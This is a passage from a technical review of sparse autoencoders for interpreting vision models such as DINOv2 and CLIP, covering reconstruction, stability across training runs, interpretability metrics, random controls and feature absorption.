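Fel and colleagues compared three SAEs (ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU) with semi-NMF and convex NMF on ConvNeXt, DINO, SigLIP and a vision transformer. They fitted each method to ImageNet activations at several levels of sparsity. On all four models, the SAEs had lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity than the two NMF methods. In a DINOv2 comparison, the three SAEs reached an R² of 84% to 90%, semi-NMF reached 67.4% and convex NMF reached 55.5%.

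These gaps are large, but the constraints can't explain the result for semi-NMF. Semi-NMF allows any dictionary and any codes that are zero or positive, including those an SAE finds. Its best possible solution is therefore at least as good as the SAE's, so the difference must come from training. Fel and colleagues trained both NMF methods by gradient descent with an L1 penalty, which shrinks codes. But the ReLU SAE also had an L1 penalty and still scored 16 points higher than semi-NMF, so shrinkage alone is probably not the reason. The comparison shows that SAEs are easier to train well at this scale, without showing that semi-NMF is a worse description of the activations.

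Papadimitriou and colleagues found the same ordering on 600,000 embeddings of COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, from four models that process both images and text (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2). At equal sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better than semi-NMF, and BatchTopK did slightly better than the other SAEs. This extends the result to more models, but the replication is not fully independent because Thomas Fel worked on both studies.

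Valentin and colleagues tested a stronger classical method. Ordinary K-SVD is too slow for millions of activations because it updates atoms one at a time. Their version, DB-KSVD (double-batch K-SVD), updates many atoms in parallel and uses only part of the data in each iteration. It learned 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million language-model activations in about 8 minutes. They estimate that ordinary K-SVD would need more than 30 days.

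For vision, they learned 4,096 atoms from the class tokens of about 1.3 million ImageNet images, using DINOv2-S, which has 384 numbers per token, and DINOv2-B, which has 768. They compared DB-KSVD with a TopK SAE on the share of variance explained and on how accurately a single atom could identify an ImageNet class:

| Model | k | Variance, TopK SAE | Variance, DB-KSVD | One-atom accuracy, TopK SAE | One-atom accuracy, DB-KSVD |
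|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 16 | 74.9% | 80.1% | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| DINOv2-S | 32 | 81.2% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 85.1% |
| DINOv2-S | 64 | 86.6% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 86.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 16 | 74.7% | 76.5% | 92.4% | 84.6% |
| DINOv2-B | 32 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 64 | 83.3% | 87.4% | 94.2% | 92.6% |

DB-KSVD reconstructed better in every case, but the SAE's individual atoms were always better at identifying classes. Both methods computed their codes with matching pursuit in this test, to isolate the quality of the dictionaries. This may favour DB-KSVD, which also learned its dictionary with matching pursuit, while the SAE learned its dictionary with a different encoder.

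About half of DB-KSVD's coefficients were negative, compared with about 5% of the SAE's. An atom that can have either sign covers two opposite directions, so DB-KSVD's 4,096 atoms can partly substitute for 8,192 positive-only ones. This could improve its reconstruction but make each atom less specific, which would fit both results in the table.

Valentin and colleagues take the broadly similar scores of SAEs and DB-KSVD as a sign that SAEs find strong solutions, and say that both methods may be close to the theoretical limit. I find the second suggestion less convincing, because DB-KSVD explains 5 to 8 percentage points more of the variance on DINOv2-S than SAEs do, and MP-SAE also reconstructs DINOv2 better than TopK SAEs do. There seems to be room for improvement, at least in reconstruction.

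### Measuring agreement between runs

If an atom represents something the vision model uses, we might expect to find it again when we retrain the SAE from a different random seed. The usual measure of this is stability. It pairs each atom in one dictionary with exactly one atom in the other, choosing the pairs that make the total cosine similarity as large as possible, and then takes the average:

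stability(D, D′) = the maximum over pairings π of (1/m) Σᵢ cos(Dᵢ, D′π(i))

where m is the number of atoms. Identical dictionaries score 1, even if their atoms are in a different order.

Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same DINOv2 activations:

| Method | R² | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 141.6 |
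| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 6.7 |

The methods that reconstruct best are the least stable. Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed 5% or 10% of the training data. As a first approximation, they interpret a score near 0.5 as half the atoms reappearing and half being new. But the score is an average, so it would also be 0.5 if every atom had a match 60 degrees away.

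The last column suggests that the scores of semi-NMF and convex NMF are somewhat inflated. Stable rank roughly measures how many directions the atoms spread over. For atoms of length 1, its inverse is the average squared cosine between the atoms and the direction they most have in common. This average is about 19% for semi-NMF and under 1% for the TopK SAE. If most atoms lean towards a shared direction, even badly matched atoms will be somewhat similar. This raises the minimum score we should expect, though nowhere near 0.93.

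Papadimitriou and colleagues found that instability was concentrated in rarely used atoms. They trained five BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, and the average stability was only 0.16. But 512 atoms accounted for about 99% of the total coefficient weight, and the 512 most used atoms in each run had a stability of 0.92. Those atoms alone would contribute 0.115 to the overall average, so the remaining 3,584 must average about 0.05 or less, which means they match no better than unrelated random directions would.

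This helps anyone who only needs the common features, but the rare atoms may be the interesting ones. Many people use an SAE to find something specific that they didn't know to look for, and in this dictionary a rare atom would probably not reappear after retraining. It is also unclear whether the split between common and rare atoms explains the DINOv2 scores, since the SAEs there had no dead atoms and Fel and colleagues did not weight stability by use.

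Atoms with similar directions can also behave differently, for example by firing on different patches. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this by removing an atom's contribution from a layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP, running the remaining layers, and recording how the output changed. Li then did the same with the matching atom from another SAE. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

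Li trained five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings, which varied the model, the layer and the number of atoms. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE whose atoms stayed random, so some atoms do have a counterpart with nearly the same effect. Each SAE learned from only 4,000 images, and larger training sets might give different results.

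Li also derives how much two atoms' contributions differ at the layer itself:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the atoms, ρ is the cosine between their coefficients across patches, and r is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. With r = 1 and c = 0.95, the error is 0.195 if ρ = 0.95 but 0.48 if ρ = 0.8. Only the first is below the threshold of 0.25, but the stability score would rate both pairs equally because it only uses c.

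### Building atoms from the data

Fel and colleagues suggest that SAEs are unstable partly because nothing ties their atoms to the data. In the gradient for the dictionary, one term pulls the atoms towards combinations of activations, while the other depends on the current atoms, and therefore on their initial values. If the second term is large, different seeds may lead to different dictionaries. This is only a rough explanation, since the two terms should approximately balance once training has converged.

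Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires every atom to be a weighted average of activations:

D = WA

where the entries in each row of W are zero or positive and sum to 1 (this W is separate from the encoder matrix). If two activations are (4, 0) and (0, 2), for example, an atom could be halfway between them at (2, 1), but it could not be (4, 2). The dictionary constraint is the one from convex NMF, combined with an SAE encoder.

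A full W would need a column for each of more than 250 million activations, so Fel and colleagues use k-means to summarise the activations as 32,000 centroids, C, and set D = WC. They train only W and keep the centroids fixed. Even so, with 3,840 atoms, W has about 123 million entries, compared with 2.9 million in an ordinary dictionary for 768-dimensional activations.

The strict version reconstructs worse than an unconstrained TopK SAE. Centroids are averages, so they miss the most extreme activations, and positive combinations of them can't reach everything in the data. The relaxed version adds a small correction to each atom:

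D = WC + Λ

where δ limits the length of each row of Λ. With enough relaxation, almost all of the cost disappears. On DINOv2, the relaxed version had an R² of 89.3%, compared with 89.5% for the TopK SAE, and its stability was 0.927 instead of 0.542.

That looks like a very good trade, but the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. First, in the published pseudocode W starts as an identity matrix, so each atom starts at the centroid with the same index. If separate runs use the same centroids, they start with the same dictionary, whereas ordinary SAEs start with different random ones. A fairer baseline would be a TopK SAE that also starts from those centroids in every run. Second, the relaxed version's stable rank is 5.9, so its atoms also share a common direction, which raises the minimum stability score. Li reports that Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of archetypal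 SAEs to the same two sources, their initialisation and the metric.

### Two dictionaries for one structure

Different dictionaries may also describe the same thing equally well. Suppose a model represents the orientation of an edge as a point on a circle, in a plane within activation space. One SAE learns four atoms in this plane, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Another learns four at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, using at most two atoms with positive coefficients. But each atom is 45 degrees from its match in the other dictionary, so the stability is only 0.71.

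The stability score can be lower in spaces with more dimensions. In four dimensions, every axis in one perpendicular set can have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis in another. If two SAEs each learned one of these sets, along with the opposite directions, their stability would be 0.5, close to the TopK SAE's score on DINOv2, even though their directions span the same space. Tiling, where each atom covers one stretch of a curve, can have a similar effect because different runs can divide the curve in different places.

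Some evidence supports this interpretation. Li, Gerasimov and colleagues found that subspaces reappear across seeds where individual features do not. But we can't tell from a low stability score how much of the disagreement is harmless in this way, since noisy atoms would also lower the score. To distinguish the two causes, researchers would need to compare the spaces that groups of atoms span.

If much of the disagreement between runs is harmless, making individual atoms more stable achieves less than it seems to. An archetypal SAE might place its atoms at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in every run, but the choice of those four orientations would still be arbitrary. It would make more sense to compare the plane these atoms span, which a block-sparse featurizer can learn as a single unit.

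## How learned features are scored on CLIP and DINOv2

Retraining an SAE shows whether its atoms reappear, but an atom can reappear even if people can't interpret it or the vision model doesn't use it. Researchers have several scores for interpretability and for use by the model, but a dictionary with no meaningful atoms can do well on most of them.

### Accuracy with the reconstruction in place

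Joseph and colleagues' test, in which reconstructions replace a layer's activations, shows whether a dictionary keeps the information a model uses. The usual score compares the result with setting the activations to zero:

recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when reconstructions replace the original activations, and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. The same formula works for accuracy. A score near 1 means the later layers work about as well with the reconstructions as with the originals. Joseph and colleagues report losses for CLIP and DINO, and equivalent figures for classification accuracy are hard to find.

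A dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still be useless. If its atoms are the d coordinate axes and their negatives, every activation is an exact sum of at most d atoms with positive coefficients, but the atoms are just the original neurons. Requiring sparse codes rules out this dictionary but not every bad one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

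### Classifying images from the code

Sparse probing picks the few atoms that best separate one class from the rest and trains a linear classifier on those atoms alone. A high score means a few atoms hold most of the information about the class. The strictest version uses one atom, as Valentin and colleagues did on DINOv2. But a larger dictionary has more atoms to choose from, so one may separate the class by chance. DINOv2 also already separates ImageNet classes well, so even arbitrary directions may contain some information about the class.

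Olson and colleagues gave a linear classifier the whole code, which tests whether the information survives but not whether a few atoms hold it. They trained the classifier on ImageNet and tested it on four shifted versions, which contain new photographs (V2), pencil sketches (S), photographs selected to be difficult (A), and paintings, cartoons and sculptures (R). The figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

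| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 + SAE | CLIP | CLIP + SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| V2 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| S | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| A | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| R | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

SAE features gave mixed results on unfamiliar images, although Olson and colleagues conclude that they improve generalisation. With SAE codes, DINOv2 lost almost 9 points on R, more than it gained on the other four sets combined, and a ResNet did worse on all five sets. The codes have eight times as many numbers as the activations, which gives the classifier more inputs, although SAEs trained with λ = 0 did no better than the original activations. The paper also presents SAE features as useful for detecting unfamiliar images, but its main experiments measure how well the SAE reconstructs such images, not how often a detector would be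 right.

Olson and colleagues also tested whether atoms match categories in WordNet, the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes. They find the smallest category that contains every class an atom fires on, and compute

coverage = (classes the atom fires on) / (ImageNet classes in that category)

An atom that fires on grey whales and killer whales, the two whales in ImageNet, has a coverage of 1. If it also fires on warships, the smallest category containing all three includes a large part of ImageNet, and the coverage drops to almost zero.

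Across the 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 atoms had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the 61,440 original coordinates. In layer 36, 90 atoms exactly covered a category with several classes, such as woodwind instruments or sharks and rays. The random baseline makes the coverage result better evidence than the accuracy figures, but only about one atom in a thousand scored above 0.99. Coverage also favours atoms that rarely fire, since an atom that fires on only one class automatically scores 1. It is unclear whether the random vectors fired as rarely as the atoms.

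### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score an atom by how similar the images that activate it are. They rescale the atom's coefficients to run from 0 to 1 and use a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, to measure the cosine similarity of each pair of images. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the atom:

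MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where aₙ is the rescaled coefficient for image n, sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, and the sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose an atom fires at strength 1 on two koalas with a similarity of 0.9, and at strength 0.5 on a hockey player whose similarity to each koala is 0.1. The score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.5. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That could not produce the reported scores of up to 1.00 on varied images, so the weighted average described in the text is probably what Pach and colleagues computed.)

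To compare the score with human judgement, they showed people the 16 images that most activate each of two neurons and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with MS 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two neurons' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This is good evidence that MS tracks the visible similarity that the question asked about.

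On CLIP's class tokens, the best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best atom of a BatchTopK SAE with no more atoms than dimensions scored between 0.57 and 0.73. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested portion of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, reached 0.82 to 0.86 at the same width. With 64 times as many atoms as dimensions, both designs reached 1.00. Sparser codes also scored higher but reconstructed activations less accurately. The Matryoshka SAE's R² was 31.3% with one active atom and 74.9% with 50.

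The comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage because their values are dense. After rescaling, a typical image might have a value near 0.5 and count in the average. The neuron's score then approaches the average similarity of random ImageNet images, even if the images that activate it most have a lot in common. An SAE atom's weight is exactly zero for most images, so some of the gap could come from sparsity alone. Zeroing all but each neuron's largest values before scoring it would be one way to check.

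An atom that fires on only two near-identical photographs also scores close to 1. The scores of 1.00 are for the best of tens of thousands of atoms, but scores across the whole dictionary rose up to an expansion factor of four and then fell. MS can also miss real concepts. An atom for the colour red might fire on apples, buses and sunsets, whose DINOv2 embeddings may not be similar.

### Explaining atoms in words

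Another approach tests whether a description of an atom can predict when it fires. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted such a test from language models in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have a model caption every cell. A language model reads the captions and coefficients for five images that strongly activate an atom, and proposes a concept. It then predicts the coefficients for five more such images and five random ones, using only the captions and the proposed concept. The autointerpretability score (AIS) is the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients.

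Shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. A study with 16 people found a correlation of 0.62 between human and model scores, but it covered only two atoms and 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. A low AIS is hard to interpret because the captions may leave out the property that activates the atom.

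Chiaburu and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on patch tokens from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, using three image datasets:

| SAE | Atoms active | R² | Mean MS | Mean AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.003–0.106 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.002–0.058 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.0004–0.015 | 0.28–0.43 |

All of them reconstruct well, and R² does little to predict which have atoms that the language model can explain. MS and AIS did not correlate either. The MS values are far below those of Pach and colleagues. Chiaburu and colleagues link this gap to training on patches instead of whole images. Another possible reason is the printed MS formula, which divides by the number of pairs and so would give a tiny score to any atom that rarely fires. The sparsest SAEs do have the lowest MS scores.

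The six ReLU dictionaries trained separately for the standard vision transformer and SigLIP on three datasets all have a coherence (the largest cosine between two atoms) of 0.2111. This suggests that training barely moved the atoms from a shared random start. With half the atoms active, an encoder could plausibly reconstruct activations from almost random atoms. If so, these dictionaries are effectively a random baseline, and they have a higher AIS than the TopK SAEs.

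### Agreement with human annotations

If people have already labelled the concepts in each image, we can check whether an atom fires on the images that have a given label. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this with CUB, a set of bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes such as breast pattern, and COCO, a set of images labelled with the objects in each scene. They treat an atom as either on or off for each image, and measure how well it matches an attribute by F₁, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of images on which the atom fires that have the attribute, and recall is the share of images with the attribute on which the atom fires.

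Several atoms may divide one attribute between them, so Klotz and colleagues also match small groups. Suppose images 1 to 4 show striped bellies, atom A fires on images 1 and 2, and atom B fires on images 3, 4 and 5. Their procedure, fully-binary matching pursuit, works as follows:

1. It picks A, which has an F₁ of 0.67 compared with 0.57 for B.
2. It removes images 1 and 2 from the target and looks for the atom that best matches images 3 and 4, which is B.
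3. It counts the group as on if either atom is on. The group fires on images 1 to 5, for an F₁ of 0.89, so it keeps B.

The procedure stops when adding another atom no longer helps or the group reaches a maximum size, which was three atoms in the main experiments. The MATCHScore is the average F₁ over all attributes.

An uninformative atom can get a fairly high MATCHScore. If half the images have an attribute, an atom that is always on has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F₁ of 0.67. Larger dictionaries also contain more atoms that match an attribute by chance. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. It is harder to correct for the opposite error, where an atom gets no credit for detecting a real feature that nobody labelled.

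A match could also come from a correlated background, such as water behind ducks. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, for example by changing a solid breast to a spotted one, and checked the results by hand. Their TAPAScore is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change, from before the edit to after it, in whether the atoms matched to the added attribute are on. Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. The score is 2 if the right atoms always switch on and off, and 0 if nothing changes. On COCO the edits only remove objects, so the maximum is 1.

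A high average MS is poor evidence that an SAE has learned anything. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs on CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. In both cases MATCHScore fell clearly and TAPAScore fell almost to zero, but average MS barely changed. MS may still be useful for choosing between single atoms, which is what Pach and colleagues designed it for.

Even the trained SAEs matched the attributes much less well than linear classifiers trained with labels on the same CLIP activations. The activations contain information about the attributes that no small group of atoms isolates. Groups of atoms did better than single atoms throughout, which suggests that the SAEs often split a labelled concept across several atoms.

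A better match did not always mean a better response to the edits. As TopK dictionaries on CUB grew from 128 to 2,048 atoms, their MATCHScore generally rose, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. On COCO, the TAPAScore eventually fell for three of the four SAE designs. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. The CUB result may partly reflect a lack of data, since CUB has only about 12,000 photographs, or three per atom in their largest dictionary. That explanation is weaker for COCO, which is much larger.

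### Changing an atom and watching the output

TAPAScore measures how atoms respond when the image changes. We can also change an atom and observe the effect on the model, which tests whether later layers respond to that atom. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAEs on patch tokens to generate hypotheses for such tests.

Pach and colleagues intervened on LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They set one atom to a chosen value in every token that CLIP passes on. When they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem, raising a "pencil" atom added attributes of pencils to the poem, and raising it further made the poem entirely about pencils. Setting a "knife" atom to negative values made LLaVA stop mentioning the knives in a photograph.

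They also measured the effect of 1,000 atoms. For each one, they asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word, and used CLIP to compare that word with the 16 images that most activate the atom. The average similarity rose from 0.212 without the intervention to 0.259 with it. For comparison, ImageNet photographs have an average similarity of 0.185 to a random class name and 0.283 to the correct one.

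This shows that LLaVA responds predictably to the atoms, but it may not show that each atom is one concept. The images that most activate any direction are those whose activations extend furthest along it. Pushing CLIP's tokens along a random direction might therefore also make LLaVA describe that direction's top images, even if they had little in common. The experiment compares steering only with no steering, so it can't distinguish an atom that represents one concept from a random direction.

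### Random directions and untrained networks

Random controls matter because some of these tests barely distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues fixed either the atoms or the pattern of active atoms at random values and ran three tests that are common in language-model research. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

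Another control is to train the SAE as usual, but on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights can have autointerpretability scores close to those for trained models. An untrained network may preserve sparse structure in its input, so the SAE's features could reflect the data rather than anything the network learned.

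Vision studies have used some of these controls. Olson and colleagues used random vectors, Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE, and Li's ablation study included SAEs with random atoms. None of these studies trains an SAE on a vision model with random weights. That test would be valuable because images have a lot of structure before any network processes them, including correlations between nearby pixels and repeated textures.

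### A 32,000-atom dictionary for DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the largest interpretability demonstration for a vision foundation model. They used DINOv2 Base, which turns an image into 261 tokens: 256 patch tokens, a class token and four registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. Their relaxed archetypal SAE has 32,000 atoms, of which an average of 8 are active per token, and is built on 128,000 cluster centres from 1.4 million images. After 50 passes over the data, its R² was above 88%.

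To find out which atoms a task relies on, Fel and colleagues rewrote linear classifiers in terms of the dictionary. If a classifier has weights w, then x ≈ zD implies

x · w ≈ z₁(D₁ · w) + z₂(D₂ · w) + …

so each atom's contribution is its coefficient times its inner product with w. They compared three tasks:

- **Classification** on ImageNet draws on a wide range of atoms, including the "Elsewhere" atoms described below.
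- **Segmentation**, which assigns each patch to an object or surface, relies on atoms for borders. All of the top 50 fire along the edges of objects, whether those are animal ears or towers.
- **Depth estimation** uses three groups of atoms. They respond to perspective lines, to shadows and soft changes in light, and to transitions between fine and coarse texture. Fel and colleagues separated the groups by filtering the images, for instance with a blur that removes shadows, and recording which atoms changed.

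An "Elsewhere" atom fires on many patches of an image that contains a certain object, but not on the object itself. It stops firing when the object is removed, so it is not just a background detector. Fel and colleagues interpret it as negation, roughly "the object is in this image but not in this patch". They also mention a simpler possibility, that the model spreads evidence about the object over the surrounding patches. The removal test fits both explanations, because attention lets every patch token receive information from the whole image. Either way, a heatmap of the atom would mislead anyone who assumed that an atom describes the patches it fires on.

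Fel and colleagues began by assuming a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which features are sparse and almost perpendicular. Several findings made them doubt it:

- More pairs of atoms had large cosines, positive or negative, than in a random dictionary or in one that spreads its atoms as evenly as possible.
- The atoms were concentrated in a limited number of directions, and the atoms for each task even more so.
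- Three atoms fired on a very large number of tokens and encoded position, so the codes were not entirely sparse.
- Within one image, the patch tokens varied smoothly and stayed close to a low-dimensional surface, even after the researchers removed the directions that encode position.

The first two findings are weaker than the others because an archetypal SAE keeps its atoms close to averages of activations. The smaller relaxed archetypal SAE on DINOv2 also had atoms that shared a common direction. A better baseline would be random weighted averages of the same cluster centres. Some pairs of atoms also pointed in opposite directions, which is compatible with linear features because an SAE with only positive coefficients needs two atoms for a feature that can take either sign.

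Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It describes a token as a sum of a few parts, each a weighted average of landmark points. For a patch showing a rabbit, one part might be a mixture of animal landmarks close to "rabbit", while the others give the patch's position and depth. A concept is then a point or region rather than a direction that extends indefinitely. This would explain why pushing an activation further along an atom eventually stops helping, since past the landmark the activation no longer resembles any real one.

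Attention provides a natural mechanism for the hypothesis. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1, and a layer adds up the outputs of its heads. But this is true of every transformer with standard attention, including an untrained one, so it doesn't show that the landmarks are meaningful. Fel and colleagues also found that about ten landmarks per image reconstruct that image's tokens at least as well as the SAE does, but the landmarks have the advantage of being chosen separately for each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all of them. Fel and colleagues present the idea as a working hypothesis and prove that the final activations alone generally can't determine the separate parts.

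### Atoms shared by images and text

CLIP and similar models place images and captions in one space, so we might expect a "dog" atom to fire for both photographs of dogs and captions that mention them. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with a modality score:

modality score = (mean coefficient on images) / (mean coefficient on images + mean coefficient on captions)

A score of 1 means the atom fires only for images, and 0 means it fires only for captions. A score of 0.5 doesn't guarantee a shared concept, because an atom that fires for photographs of dogs and captions about cars could also score 0.5.

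Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most of the heavily used atoms in their SAEs fired only for images or only for captions, so they used a bridge score to find links between image atoms and caption atoms. The score for a pair of atoms is the cosine between them multiplied by how strongly they fire together on matching images and captions. On this account, the model connects images and text through pairs of related atoms, each of which fires mostly for one or the other.

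Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that atoms shared by images and text account for the alignment between them. They assume a shared concept has the same average squared coefficient for images and captions. They train a matching-pursuit SAE with a small extra term that encourages matching images and captions to have similar codes. On six CLIP-like models, the extra term lowered R² by at most 0.022. The ratio of image-text alignment due to shared atoms to that due to single-modality atoms rose by a factor of 1.6 to 13, depending on the model.

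The extra term favours shared atoms, so finding more of them is not strong evidence on its own. Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore tested SAEs with and without the term on synthetic data. When the image and caption versions of a concept had different directions, both SAEs recovered the true dictionary about equally well, so the term did not seem to create false shared atoms. When the directions were the same, the SAE with the term scored 0.52 for matching the true pattern of active atoms, and the ordinary one scored 0.29.

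They also removed all the single-modality atoms and measured how well the remaining atoms could match images with captions. For the new SAE, recall fell by at most 0.021 on five of the models, but by 0.125 on the smaller CLIP model. Recall was measured on reconstructed embeddings, not the originals. Removing these atoms also closed most of the gap that normally separates image embeddings from caption embeddings.

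With ordinary SAEs, recall on the smaller CLIP model fell by 0.224, so some of the atoms that fired for only one modality carried shared information. This helps reconcile the two accounts, because Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained their SAEs without the extra term.

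## Feature splitting, absorption and tiling

An SAE's atoms often fail to line up one-to-one with concepts. Researchers have names for four ways this can happen:

| Pattern | What the dictionary does | Visual example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A wider dictionary has several narrow atoms where a smaller one had a single broad atom | "Dog" becomes "beagle", "poodle" and "dalmatian" |
| Absorption | A broad atom remains, but doesn't fire where a narrower atom does | "Dog" fires for every breed except dalmatians |
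| Composition | One atom stands for two features that occur together | "Skis and snow" |
| Tiling | Many atoms each cover one region of a continuous range | One atom for edges near 0 degrees, another for edges near 20 degrees |

After a clean split, the breed atoms together still fire for every dog. After absorption, an atom that looks like a general dog detector does not fire for dalmatians, and its top images would not reveal this. Tiling resembles splitting, but orientations have no natural boundaries, so where one atom's range ends and the next begins is arbitrary.

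Researchers sometimes use "splitting" for other things. Klotz and colleagues illustrate it with a striped belly, which an SAE might represent with one atom for stripes and one for bellies. But a striped belly combines two features, and two reusable atoms may well describe it better than one. Their matching procedure also wouldn't detect this case, because the pair would count as active whenever one of its atoms was, including on striped wings and plain bellies.

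### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose a model represents "dog" as the direction (1, 0) and whatever is special about dalmatians as (0, 1). Every dalmatian is a dog, so a dalmatian patch has the activation (1, 1), and a patch showing another breed has (1, 0). Two dictionaries reconstruct both patches exactly:

| Atoms | Code for another breed | Code for a dalmatian |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
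| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) |

We want the first dictionary, but the second needs only one active atom for a dalmatian because its second atom has absorbed the dog direction. This lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, and under TopK it frees an atom for something else in the patch. A one-pass encoder can compute these activations, since the encoder column (1, −1) makes the dog atom fire at strength 1 for other breeds and 0 for dalmatians.

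Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced the same effect by training an SAE on four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the broader feature's atom stopped firing wherever the narrower feature was present, and the narrower feature's atom became a mixture of both. The atoms for the other two features stayed correct. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this arrangement. Superposition can't be the cause, because the space has far more dimensions than features.

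They then looked for absorption in language models, using the first letters of words. One atom in an SAE on Gemma 2 2B appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F₁ of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", where an atom for that specific word fired instead. Removing the "short" atom's contribution damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but not if they had first removed the atom's component along the "starts with S" direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it includes only cases where the main atoms are completely inactive and a single other atom dominates.

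Vision models have many hierarchies that could cause absorption, but the evidence that it happens in them is indirect. In Klotz and colleagues' matching test, groups of atoms did better than single atoms, which could be due to splitting, absorption or both. A direct test would take photographs that a linear classifier recognises as dogs but on which the dog atom is inactive, and check which other atoms supply the dog direction. This would be harder in late layers, because attention moves information between patches. Chanin and colleagues had a similar problem in Gemma, where they could not apply their measure past layer 17 because attention had already moved the first-letter information to another token.

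### When splitting is useful detail

Chanin and colleagues describe a split between uppercase and lowercase L, which they don't consider a problem because both atoms are easy to identify. Splitting "dog" into breeds is similar. A classifier that has to tell beagles from poodles needs the distinction, so a dictionary with only a "dog" atom would miss something the model represents. Splitting is more clearly an error when a person can't name any difference between the parts and the model doesn't use one, for example if two atoms each fire on an arbitrary half of all beagles.

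The parts of a split feature may still work as a group. For JumpReLU SAEs on the bird dataset CUB, Klotz and colleagues found that as the dictionary grew, the match between an attribute and its best single atom slowly fell while the match with the best group mostly rose, as we would expect from splitting. When the attribute was edited in the image, groups kept responding about equally well as the dictionary grew, but single atoms responded less well beyond a dictionary size of 512. For this design, splitting seems to be much more of a problem for reading single atoms than for reading groups. Large TopK dictionaries did worse, because their TAPAScore dropped for groups too.

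No dictionary width avoids the problem, because a small dictionary has to leave out breeds and a large one may have no reliable atom for "dog".

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs try to keep both levels. The usual version nests portions of the dictionary, such as the first eighth, the first quarter, the first half and the whole, and adds up their reconstruction errors:

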